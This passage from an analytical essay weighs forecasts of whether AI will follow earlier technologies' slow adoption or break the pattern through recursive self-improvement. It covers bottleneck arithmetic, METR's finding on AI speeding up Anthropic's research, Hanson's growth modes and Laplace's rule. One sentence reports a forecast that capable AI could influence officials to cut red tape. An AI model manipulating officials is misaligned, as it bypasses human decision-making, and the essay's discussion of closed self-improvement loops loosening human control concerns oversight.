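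| Adaptation | Perhaps software made for each team instead of for the mass market | Organisations, laws and regulators have to change |

Faster progress in methods does not remove the limits that come later. By playing against itself, the program AlphaZero became better at chess than any person within hours. Driverless cars also learned from their own driving, but took more than two decades because developers could expand each round of testing only as far as safety allowed.

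Early use can lag even when a product reaches everyone at once. Narayanan and Kapoor's follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), gives the example of ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which reason before they answer. Almost a year after their release, fewer than 1% of users were using them on any given day. But use can also rise quickly once an obstacle is removed. It rose dramatically when OpenAI made ChatGPT choose the model automatically, so that users did not have to learn anything.

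Adaptation is the slowest stage because it often requires many organisations to act together. Air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of not modernising are now obvious. Narayanan says adaptation to AI has hardly begun, even in software, and expects it to take a couple of decades. His main precedent is the forty years that factories took to adapt to electricity. The comparison is loose, because an office that adopts AI does not have to wait for grid power or for an old plant to wear out. But factories also needed time to work out new routines, and firms adopting AI may face the same delay.

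### Why AI might break the pattern

In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander and others from the group behind *AI 2027* first dispute Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence that adoption is slow. Narayanan and Kapoor had looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most still rely on decades-old statistical techniques. Alexander and his colleagues reply that courts and hospitals are the most cautious users, while the boldest users set the pace. They cite a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to buy anything.

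The *guide to understanding AI as normal technology* cites an American Medical Association survey in which only about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier. The two surveys must have counted different things, and neither measured how often AI changed a doctor's decision.

A deeper objection is that AI could itself do the work that slowed the adoption of earlier technologies. Engineers and managers had to redesign factories for electric motors, whereas an AI system can draft new floor plans, procedures and training materials. The AI Futures Project compares using a language model to consulting a paralegal, which a lawyer can do without reorganising the firm. It also expects very capable systems to help overcome political obstacles, for instance by influencing officials to cut red tape. However, a hospital's staff, insurers and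 regulator may all want different things, and they would still have to resolve those disagreements even if AI gave them a better plan.

The group also attributes the slow progress of driverless cars to how inefficiently past AI systems learned. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some drive passably after ten or twenty hours, so an AI system that learned as efficiently would not need two decades of practice. But more efficient learning would not shorten the separate task of proving that a design is safe.

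AI might also act less like a new tool than like a new population of workers. Economists often write output as

Y = K^0.4 × L^0.6

where *K* is machinery and buildings and *L* is labour. Doubling *K* alone raises output by only 32%, because the same number of people have to use twice as much equipment. Doubling both doubles output. Electric motors and lorries added to *K*, while the workforce grew slowly. If AI systems could do everything that workers do, companies could buy more of both and use the extra output to pay for still more. Growth would no longer depend on the number of people, which is why many economic models of explosive growth start from this assumption.

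Employers could treat AI systems as extra workers only if the systems could do a job unsupervised. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan reports tests of models released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five to ten percentage points. A system that completes 70% of a company's tasks scores 70% on standard tests whether or not its failures are predictable. If it always succeeds at the same tasks, the company can hand those over entirely, but if it fails unpredictably, someone has to check everything. Narayanan gave these results in July 2026, and newer models may have narrowed the gap between accuracy and reliability.

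### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

The weak links that Charles Jones uses to explain steady growth also appear in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), which he wrote with the economists Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones. In their model, doing more of one task cannot easily make up for doing less of another, so growth depends mainly on essential tasks that are hard to improve.

Take a process of 100 steps that each last a day, one after another. If AI makes 90 of the steps instant, the other ten still take ten days, so the whole process is only ten times as fast. In general, if AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast, the speed of the whole process rises by a factor of

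1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Total speed-up if AI is 100 times as fast | Total speed-up if AI is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 50 | 100 |
| 100% | 100 | No limit |

The last few steps to be automated matter most. If AI does its steps instantly, raising the share it does from 90% to 99% makes the whole process ten times faster, the same gain as from automating the first 90%. Once AI does every step, only the machines limit the speed, and in the economists' model growth can then keep accelerating. A forecaster who sees a modest effect while people still do a tenth of the work therefore cannot assume that the effect will stay modest when they do none.

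Software is an early test. Narayanan estimates that coding and debugging made up perhaps a third of a software engineer's work. The rest was finding out what customers needed, fitting the program into their systems, and testing and maintaining it. Even if AI made coding and debugging instant, engineers would be at most 1.5 times as fast. In a September 2026 note, Narayanan observes that many teams now have AI write nearly all of their code but release software only moderately faster.

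Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI-testing nonprofit METR, discusses the same limit for AI companies. If programmers spend half their time on other work and that work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can at most double their output of useful code. If their output more than doubles, the company has either found a way around the bottleneck or started writing less valuable code, such as code to test ideas it would once have dropped.

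The formula measures how long one project takes, which can differ from how much is produced in total. Suppose a drug needs five years in the laboratory and ten in clinical trials. Instant laboratory work would cut the total from 15 years to ten, a speed-up of only 1.5 times. But if AI found ten times as many promising drugs, and hospitals could run ten times as many trials at once, patients would eventually get ten times as many new drugs a year. People can also remove a slow step instead of speeding it up, as factory owners did when they took out their line shafts.

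### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

The case for treating AI as an exception depends most on recursive self-improvement, a research process that speeds itself up. The AI Futures Project compares doubters to people who thought in early 2020 that a pandemic was unlikely because pandemics are rare. People who looked at how fast the new virus was spreading did better. The group admits that other alarms came to nothing, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910. The example therefore doesn't show which method usually works, but it does show that forecasters should depart from the reference class when they can already see a mechanism for rapid change, which for AI would be recursive self-improvement.

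For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR spent eleven weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewing staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to three times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

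METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI but considered that number very uncertain. People still ran the research and used AI mainly as an assistant.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, staff with access to the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Even if they were right, a bottleneck could explain a twelvefold gain for individuals alongside a twofold gain for the company. If staff did 55% of the work 12 times as fast and the rest at the old speed, the whole process would run about twice as fast.

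Outsiders cannot fully check METR's conclusions, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details could help competitors go faster, and that AI was speeding up research by an amount that was hard to determine. METR's researchers also disagreed on some points, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The measure covers tasks with answers that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the gain in useful ability. Progress in the earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is.

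*Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, mentions critics who point out that Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing even faster than its models' abilities. This does not contradict METR's work on why progress had accelerated, but it means that AI's help with research has not replaced the need for ever more chips.

The essay also distinguishes strong recursion from weak recursion, in which a technology is an important input to its own production. For example, steam engines pumped water out of the mines that supplied their coal, and engineers have long used computers to design computer chips. Neither loop led to explosive growth, because people still did essential parts of the work. A research process that needed no people would have no precedent among the earlier technologies.

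Forecasters disagree about how close that is. METR saw no important bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this finding. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He adds that the result surprised METR's staff, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed its development. The forecast rested mainly on an estimate that AI was already speeding up one company's research, so it adds little independent support to METR's finding.

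The writer Ramez Naam, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, calculates that the feedback from better AI to faster AI research would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In the simplest version of such a loop, each improvement leads to a further one that is *r* times as large, and the total is

1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r)

as long as *r* is below 1. A loop five times too weak has an *r* of 0.2, so an initial gain of 1 grows to 1.25 and stops there. At an *r* of 1 or more, the gains never die out. Naam published his estimate in September, before METR's report, and says that he could be wrong and that better data are needed.

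In November, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argued that internal data from OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real research than test results imply. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completed 80% of the time also grew far more slowly from June to October than the *AI 2027* scenario had projected. Naam and METR could both be right, since METR measured progress on well-specified tasks and real research is messier.

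### Limits that better AI does not remove

Narayanan and Kapoor's main answer is that even a self-improving AI would meet limits outside itself. A new medicine needs trials that often involve thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years. Nobody, however intelligent, can forecast the exact weather a year ahead, because tiny errors in measuring today's weather grow too quickly. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* similarly distinguishes faster progress in models from faster change in the economy, and says better models would probably remove fewer of the barriers between the two than people often assume.

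The argument is weaker when it assumes that AI cannot go far beyond what people can already do. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained teams at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The AI Futures Project agrees that such tasks have a limit, but sees no reason why today's best people should have reached it. Superforecasters, for example, surpassed the best professional pundits, whose accuracy someone in 1980 might have taken as the limit of forecasting.

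Narayanan also said in July 2026 that language models seemed nowhere close to matching the great flashes of insight in human science. Two months later, AI solved a major open problem in mathematics. That result counts against his view of AI's creativity, but less so against his more general claim that AI does best where its answers can be checked, as proofs can be.

Another reply is that AI need not spread through the whole economy to change the world. The AI Futures Project cares most about adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and already use their newest models, so the usual delays hardly apply to them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this, writing in a May 2026 essay on government intervention that an attacker can cause harm without the slow process of organisational adoption. The speed limits they describe therefore apply to economic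 output more than to shifts in power.

They also acknowledge that they could be wrong. The *guide* says that limits outside AI would hold even if AI improved itself, but adds in a footnote that its whole thesis is more likely to be wrong in that case. In his July lecture, Narayanan defended the framework "unless and until" a break such as recursive self-improvement occurs. By September, he was warning that a fully closed self-improvement loop could upset the balance that keeps people in control, and he called it a better target for regulation than computing power. He still doubts that such a loop would lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

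### Where the predictions differ

| Question | Narayanan and Kapoor | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|
| What will the world be like in 2027? | Much like 2025 | AI can probably replace the best AI researchers |
| What if AI can do every well-defined research task? | People remain a bottleneck in the work between tasks | Research speeds up until AI far surpasses people |
| How long until AI transforms the economy? | Decades | Probably less than 25 years, and perhaps only a few |
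| Can AI forecast elections better than trained teams? | Not meaningfully | Probably, though perhaps not by much |

Much of the news about AI fits both views. Both sides expect models to keep improving, and the guide says that neither a disappointing release nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of the thesis. Weak effects on productivity so far are also consistent with both views, since people still do many of the essential steps. Neither side expects one dramatic moment. The AI Futures Project predicts a smooth curve that becomes very steep.

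Evidence from inside AI companies should be more informative. Anthropic rates how independently AI does its research tasks, and in September the share at the highest level was still zero. If that share approaches 100% and research hardly speeds up, Narayanan will be right about the human bottleneck. If progress becomes many times faster, he will be wrong about AI research, but not necessarily about hospitals or factories. An AI company can reorganise its own work as freely as Ford could at Highland Park. The speed at which AI changes industries where many owners, workers and regulators have to agree is therefore a better test of whether it departs from the pattern of earlier technologies.

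## Other reference classes and how to combine them

In time, we will learn from driverless cars, hospitals and AI companies how closely AI follows earlier inventions, but anyone who needs a forecast now must first choose what to compare AI to. AI is an invention, but it could also be a new source of economic growth, a weapon or a new supply of labour, and each description leads to a different forecast.

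Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A life insurer faces it when a 60-year-old smoker who runs marathons applies for cover, because smokers and marathon runners of that age die at different rates and the applicant belongs to both groups. Hájek notes in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that philosophers usually blame the problem on the theory that defines probability as a frequency, but he argues that versions of the main rival theories have it too. So someone who states a personal degree of belief about AI without counting any cases still faces it.

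The insurer can look for data on smokers who run marathons, but forecasters have no earlier AI to look up, so they have to choose among broader classes. *Inside Outside View* gives the example of two people forecasting the internet, one by comparing it to the invention of agriculture and the other by comparing it to television. Both can say they are taking the outside view, and neither has a way to settle whose comparison is right.

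The inventions of the past 150 years are the best-documented reference class. Growth per head stayed near 2% a year as they spread, so a forecaster who relies on them would expect AI to keep it there or move it by a few tenths of a point. But people did the inventing and much of the essential work throughout that period, and those who expect explosive growth think AI will change that.

### Shifts in the growth rate itself

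A longer view of history suggests much faster economic growth. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), the economist Robin Hanson modelled world output over two million years as three modes of growth, each with its own steady doubling time.

| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times |
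| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times |

If a fourth mode sped growth up by as much as farming did, the economy would double every 1.3 weeks (6.3 years divided by 246), or every 2.3 weeks (6.3 years divided by 144) if the speedup matched industry's. Even at the slower rate, output would grow several million-fold in a year. Hanson thought such a shift was likely within a century, if faster modes were possible at all.

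The world economy was doubling only about every 15 years when he wrote, not every 6.3. Hanson explained the gap by the way one mode gives way to the next. If *x* is the output of the old mode and *y* that of the new one, total output is

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Change is sharp when *a* is high, because the new mode replaces the old one, and slow when *a* is near zero, because each mode depends on the other. Hanson estimated *a* at 2.4 for farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, and at 0.094 for industry. On his figures, the industrial mode would not overtake the old one until 2020.

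That date allows a rough test. When one mode overtakes the other, the model's growth rate is the average of the two modes' rates, or about 5.5% a year, and the economy doubles in 12 or 13 years. The world economy has recently grown by roughly 3% a year, which means it takes more than 20 years to double. The model's growth rate was also too low for the twentieth century. When fitted only to data up to 1900, it implied that output would grow 22-fold over the century, but output grew 37-fold.

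Hanson's other model did better on that test, with a forecast of 35-fold growth. It adds the modes together and needs two industrial modes to fit the data, one doubling every 58 years from about 1730 and another every 15 years from about 1903. The speed-ups between modes then range from about fourfold to more than 250-fold, which implies a next doubling time anywhere from four years to less than three weeks. Doubling in four years means growing 19% a year, which is slower than what forecasters usually call explosive growth. The forecast therefore depends heavily on whether the Industrial Revolution counts as one shift or two.

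The main weakness is that the three modes in the table provide only two speed-ups. Hanson got a third by comparing hunting with the evolution of animal brains, whose maximum size doubled about every 34 million years, but brain size is not economic output. Two speed-ups that happen to be close are weak evidence about the next one. If speed-ups follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the standard 95% range for the next one, calculated from 246 and 144, runs from about 0.5 to nearly 70,000. The next doubling time could then be anything from 12 years to less than an hour.

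The early data are also poor. Hanson relied mostly on estimates by the economist Brad DeLong, who inferred ancient output from population, which is also uncertain. One contributor to *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, who had built an elaborate model of the same history, doubted that with such bad data the mathematics offered more insight than informal debate. *Hyperbolic growth* describes DeLong's figures as a fairly smooth acceleration instead of a series of growth modes. World output took 1,000 years to double after the year 0, then 600, 200, 100 and 40, and eventually 15 years in the doubling that ended in 1975. Doublings have slowed since then.

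Hanson's confidence varied. In June 1998, *Long-Run Growth Trends* gave a doubling time of between one month and four years. The December 2000 abstract of the Hanson paper gives a doubling time in days, but says the history only "weakly suggests" it. The history does show that the growth rate can change a great deal, which a forecaster would not learn from the period since 1870 alone.

### Nuclear weapons and new workers

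Nuclear weapons changed who held power much more than they changed output. In August 1945 the United States became the only country able to destroy a city with one bomb, and it kept that monopoly until the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949. Growth in American output per head stayed within its usual range. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, describes nuclear weapons as a risk to civilisation, with ordinary life continuing under deterrence and treaties. If AI followed this precedent, a government might gain a decisive military advantage from it before economists could detect an effect on productivity.

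AI would probably be harder to contain than nuclear weapons. Makrehchi points out that bombs need rare materials and large facilities, whereas AI models are easy to copy once someone releases them. He also argues that societies have eventually brought every disruptive technology under control. Nuclear weapons are weak evidence for that claim, because they are a single case with about eighty years of history, and if control had failed and led to nuclear war, there might be nobody left to record it.

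People who expect AI to spread through the economy quickly often compare it with workers instead of machines. A factory owner who buys an electric motor has to work out how to use it, but an educated immigrant can find a vacancy, learn the job and perhaps start a business without anyone redesigning the economy first. In 1980 about 125,000 Cubans reached Florida by boat, and Miami's workforce grew by about 7% within months. The city did not need decades to employ them, though economists still disagree about how their arrival affected the wages of the least educated locals.

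The AI researcher Steven Byrnes develops the comparison in *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* (2025). By artificial general intelligence (AGI), he means AI that can do what ambitious adults do, including founding companies, learning new skills and operating robots. He starts with two lessons from economics. When a population grows, people find new productive things to do, so labour keeps its value. When demand for a manufactured product grows, companies make more of it and the price tends to fall. AGI would be both labour and a manufactured product. If its price were high, companies would rush to make more of it, and if its price were low, entrepreneurs, including AI ones, would rush to find new uses for it. Byrnes concludes that supply and demand would keep increasing each other and the economy would grow by much more than 100% a year. He accepts that this conflicts with a third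 lesson, that no economy has sustained such growth.

Restrepo (2025) reaches a related result with a formal model in which computers can do all economically valuable work. Once they do every task that growth depends on, output rises in line with computing power. Wages settle at the cost of the computing power needed to replace a worker, and labour's share of national income shrinks towards zero. The blog post *AI* (2026) uses the immigrant comparison as a warning, describing AI systems as cheap workers who would undercut local wages and gradually gain influence over politics and culture.

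Immigration is better evidence that an economy can absorb new workers quickly than that it can grow explosively. No country has doubled its workforce in a year, and new workers need equipment. In the formula for output used earlier, with labour raised to the power of 0.6, doubling the workforce alone would raise output by only 52%. Byrnes's argument holds only if companies build chips, power stations and robots as fast as the AI systems find uses for them. It also applies only to AI that can work unsupervised.

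### How little a clean record proves

None of the famous inventions since the late nineteenth century caused explosive growth, which looks like strong evidence that AI won't either. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for judging such records. If an event has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the chance that it happens in the next trial is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

If something has never happened in n cases, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that it happens in the next case at 1/(n + 2). A forecaster who counts six inventions, none of which raised growth sharply, would give the seventh a one in eight chance (12.5%) of doing so. After a hundred such inventions, the chance would be about 1%.

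The count is arbitrary, though. Someone who includes only electricity and computers, because AI is also a general-purpose technology, gets 25%. Someone who adds the steam engine to the six and credits it with the Industrial Revolution has one success in seven trials, which gives 22%. Another option is to count years. Tom Davidson, in a 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argues that 120 years of steady growth are not enough to rule out another increase. Laplace's rule supports this, since it gives a 30/151, or about 20%, chance of a break in the next 30 years after 120 years without one.

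The rule also assumes that the cases are independent, but these inventions are not. With the illustrative correlation of 0.5 used earlier, a hundred inventions provide about as much evidence as two independent ones. Using two in the rule instead of a hundred raises the chance from 1% to 25%.

These percentages may all be too high, because with no trials at all the rule gives 50%. Davidson identified this as its main fault in a separate Open Philanthropy report, which used a modified rule to forecast when someone would develop AGI. As Epoch AI's *Grokking semi informative priors* explains, that report deliberately assumed that forecasters know almost nothing about how AI works. A simple version of the modified rule lets the forecaster choose a starting chance *p*, and after *n* failures the chance is

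1 / (n + 1/p)

The estimate depends mostly on the starting assumption. If the starting chance of explosive growth is 1%, six failures lower it only to 0.94%, and a hundred lower it to 0.5%. Someone who thought explosive growth unlikely has therefore learned almost nothing from six inventions, while someone who started at 50% has learned a good deal but still can't dismiss it.

### Weighting several classes

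A forecaster can use several classes instead of choosing one. *Model combination and adjustment* discusses this approach, which treats the existence of several outside views as normal. The simplest method is to estimate the chance of an outcome from each class, multiply it by a weight for how well AI fits that class, and add the results. Every number in this example is invented, including the chances in the second column:

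| Reference class | Chance of explosive growth within 30 years | Cautious weights | Middle weights | Bold weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventions since 1870 | 2% | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| Shifts in the growth rate | 30% | 5% | 15% | 30% |
| Nuclear weapons | 2% | 10% | 15% | 10% |
| New workers | 50% | 5% | 20% | 40% |
| **Combined chance** | | **6%** | **16%** | **30%** |

With the middle weights, the sum is 0.5 × 2% + 0.15 × 30% + 0.15 × 2% + 0.2 × 50%, or about 16%. The combined chance is five times as high with the bold weights as with the cautious ones, even though the forecasters agree on the chance each class implies. In the middle case, the new workers class contributes 10 of the 16 points, so these forecasters would do better to debate whether AI resembles a worker than to look for more inventions.

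New evidence can change the weights. Suppose AI systems start doing whole jobs unsupervised, and that this is four times as likely if AI belongs in the new-workers class as if it belongs in any other class. The middle weight on new workers then rises from 20% to 50%, since 0.2 × 4 / (0.2 × 4 + 0.8) = 0.5. The other weights shrink in proportion, and the combined chance of explosive growth rises from 16% to 29%.

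Averaging growth rates instead of chances would be misleading. If growth had a 90% chance of staying at 2% and a 10% chance of reaching 30%, the average would be 4.8%. Over thirty years, output would grow fourfold at 4.8%, compared with 1.8-fold at 2% and about 2,600-fold at 30%, so a forecast of 4.8% would be badly wrong either way.

Which weights matter also depends on the question. In the table, moving weight from inventions to nuclear weapons doesn't change the chance of explosive growth, because both classes imply 2%, but it would greatly raise the chance of a sudden shift in military power.

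### Objections to arguing from classes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, thinks people rely on reference classes in cases where nothing supports them. In a 2005 email exchange with Hanson, he said that no past situation was similar enough to AI for an outside view, and that people tend to choose analogies after deciding what the answer should be (Yudkowsky 2005, *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*). Hanson replied that comparisons can be useful without near-identical cases, and suggested looking at earlier predictions of events that were supposedly unlike anything before them.

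Yudkowsky's later essay, *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, calls the resulting exchanges "reference class tennis". One writer had classed a coming transformation by AI with beliefs in a new world, which he said had never come true. Hanson had classed it with the rise of farming and industry. Yudkowsky replied that he could just as well class it with the origin of life and the start of human design, and conclude that expecting things to go on as before was far too conservative. Whatever happened, someone could say afterwards that their class had been the right one.

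The essay contrasts this with the experiments that made the outside view popular. In one, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, which is when they said they usually finished. A student's past essays resemble the next one about as closely as they resemble each other, and Yudkowsky compares them to balls from a single barrel. Farming, industry and AI are not alike in that way, so the experiments don't show that an outside view of AI is reliable.

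Kokotajlo objects to the term "outside view" itself. *Taboo “Outside View”* lists very different things that people call by that name, including extrapolating a trend, deferring to experts and dismissing an idea because it sounds like science fiction. He guesses that only about a fifth of uses involve a reference class, and says that the rest gain credibility from the good reputation of that method. He would drop the term and call a comparison with few or loosely similar cases an analogy. By that standard, Hanson's growth modes, nuclear weapons and mass immigration are all analogies when applied to AI. Kokotajlo also criticises forecasters who combine several methods using weights chosen by intuition, as the table above does. A reviewer of the essay replied that people misuse plenty of useful words, and that asking what someone means by "outside view" works better than banning it.

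Yudkowsky would rather reason from how AI works, even if this yields only vague predictions. Knowing whether AI can improve itself might be a better guide than any number of past inventions, as physics was for the atomic bomb. *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* takes this approach in comparing AI with the rise of humans. The comparison depends on the idea of a threshold. A virus dies out if each patient infects 0.9 others on average, but it can spread through a whole population if each infects 1.1. The essay suggests that AI will cross a similar threshold when it can adapt to new work faster than people can.

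Detailed accounts of how something will happen also mislead people. In another experiment Yudkowsky describes, people who planned exactly where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week early, while those who only gave a date expected to finish four days early. Both groups finished about three days early, so planning in detail made the forecasts worse. Each added step also makes a detailed story about AI less likely, as it does for forecasts of social effects.

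Hanson replied to Yudkowsky that the two views lie on a continuum, and that what matters is how well people have tested the concepts they use. He asked for the track record of earlier forecasts based on ideas such as "intelligence" and "self-improvement". That is a fair demand, but his own idea of a growth mode has little record either. Forecasts are also better when they combine knowledge of the mechanism with comparison to past cases. For example, a forecaster who applies electricity's long delay to AI should check which of the same obstacles AI faces.

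Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that much of the dispute is about how history works and not about engineering. They divide the participants into "transformationalists", who think AI will transform society, and "skeptics", and identify three questions that both camps answer, often without saying so:

- Can a machine be intelligent, and could people tell if it was?
- How much of the past should a forecaster use?
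- Will new ideas appear faster than new bottlenecks?

The second question separates Hanson, who starts two million years ago, from economists who start in 1870. On the third question, Fisher and Severini describe a long argument between Ray Kurzweil, who sees exponential progress, and the forecaster Theodore Modis, who sees the middle of an S-curve. Both accept that individual technologies level off, so the same data can support either view. Modis's curves have also produced wrong forecasts. In 2005 he expected American internet use to level off at about 72% of the population, but it has since passed 90%.

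Progress in engineering has narrowed the dispute more than Fisher and Severini expected. They cite the argument that AI trained on human behaviour will not do better than people, but AI has since solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. Whether machines can be intelligent in some deeper sense now matters less for forecasting growth. The other two questions remain open. Fisher and Severini cite research suggesting that the productivity of research halves about every 13 years. If so, research effort has had to double over the same period to keep growth steady. AI could supply that effort or far more, but we cannot tell which from the past.

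Fisher and Severini also say that people who expect a transformation carry a heavy burden of proof, because they have to defend an answer to all three questions. This is true of anyone who calls the transformation inevitable. But a forecaster who is confident that growth will stay at 2% also has to assume that the period since 1870 is the right reference class, and that new ideas will continue to just keep pace with new bottlenecks.
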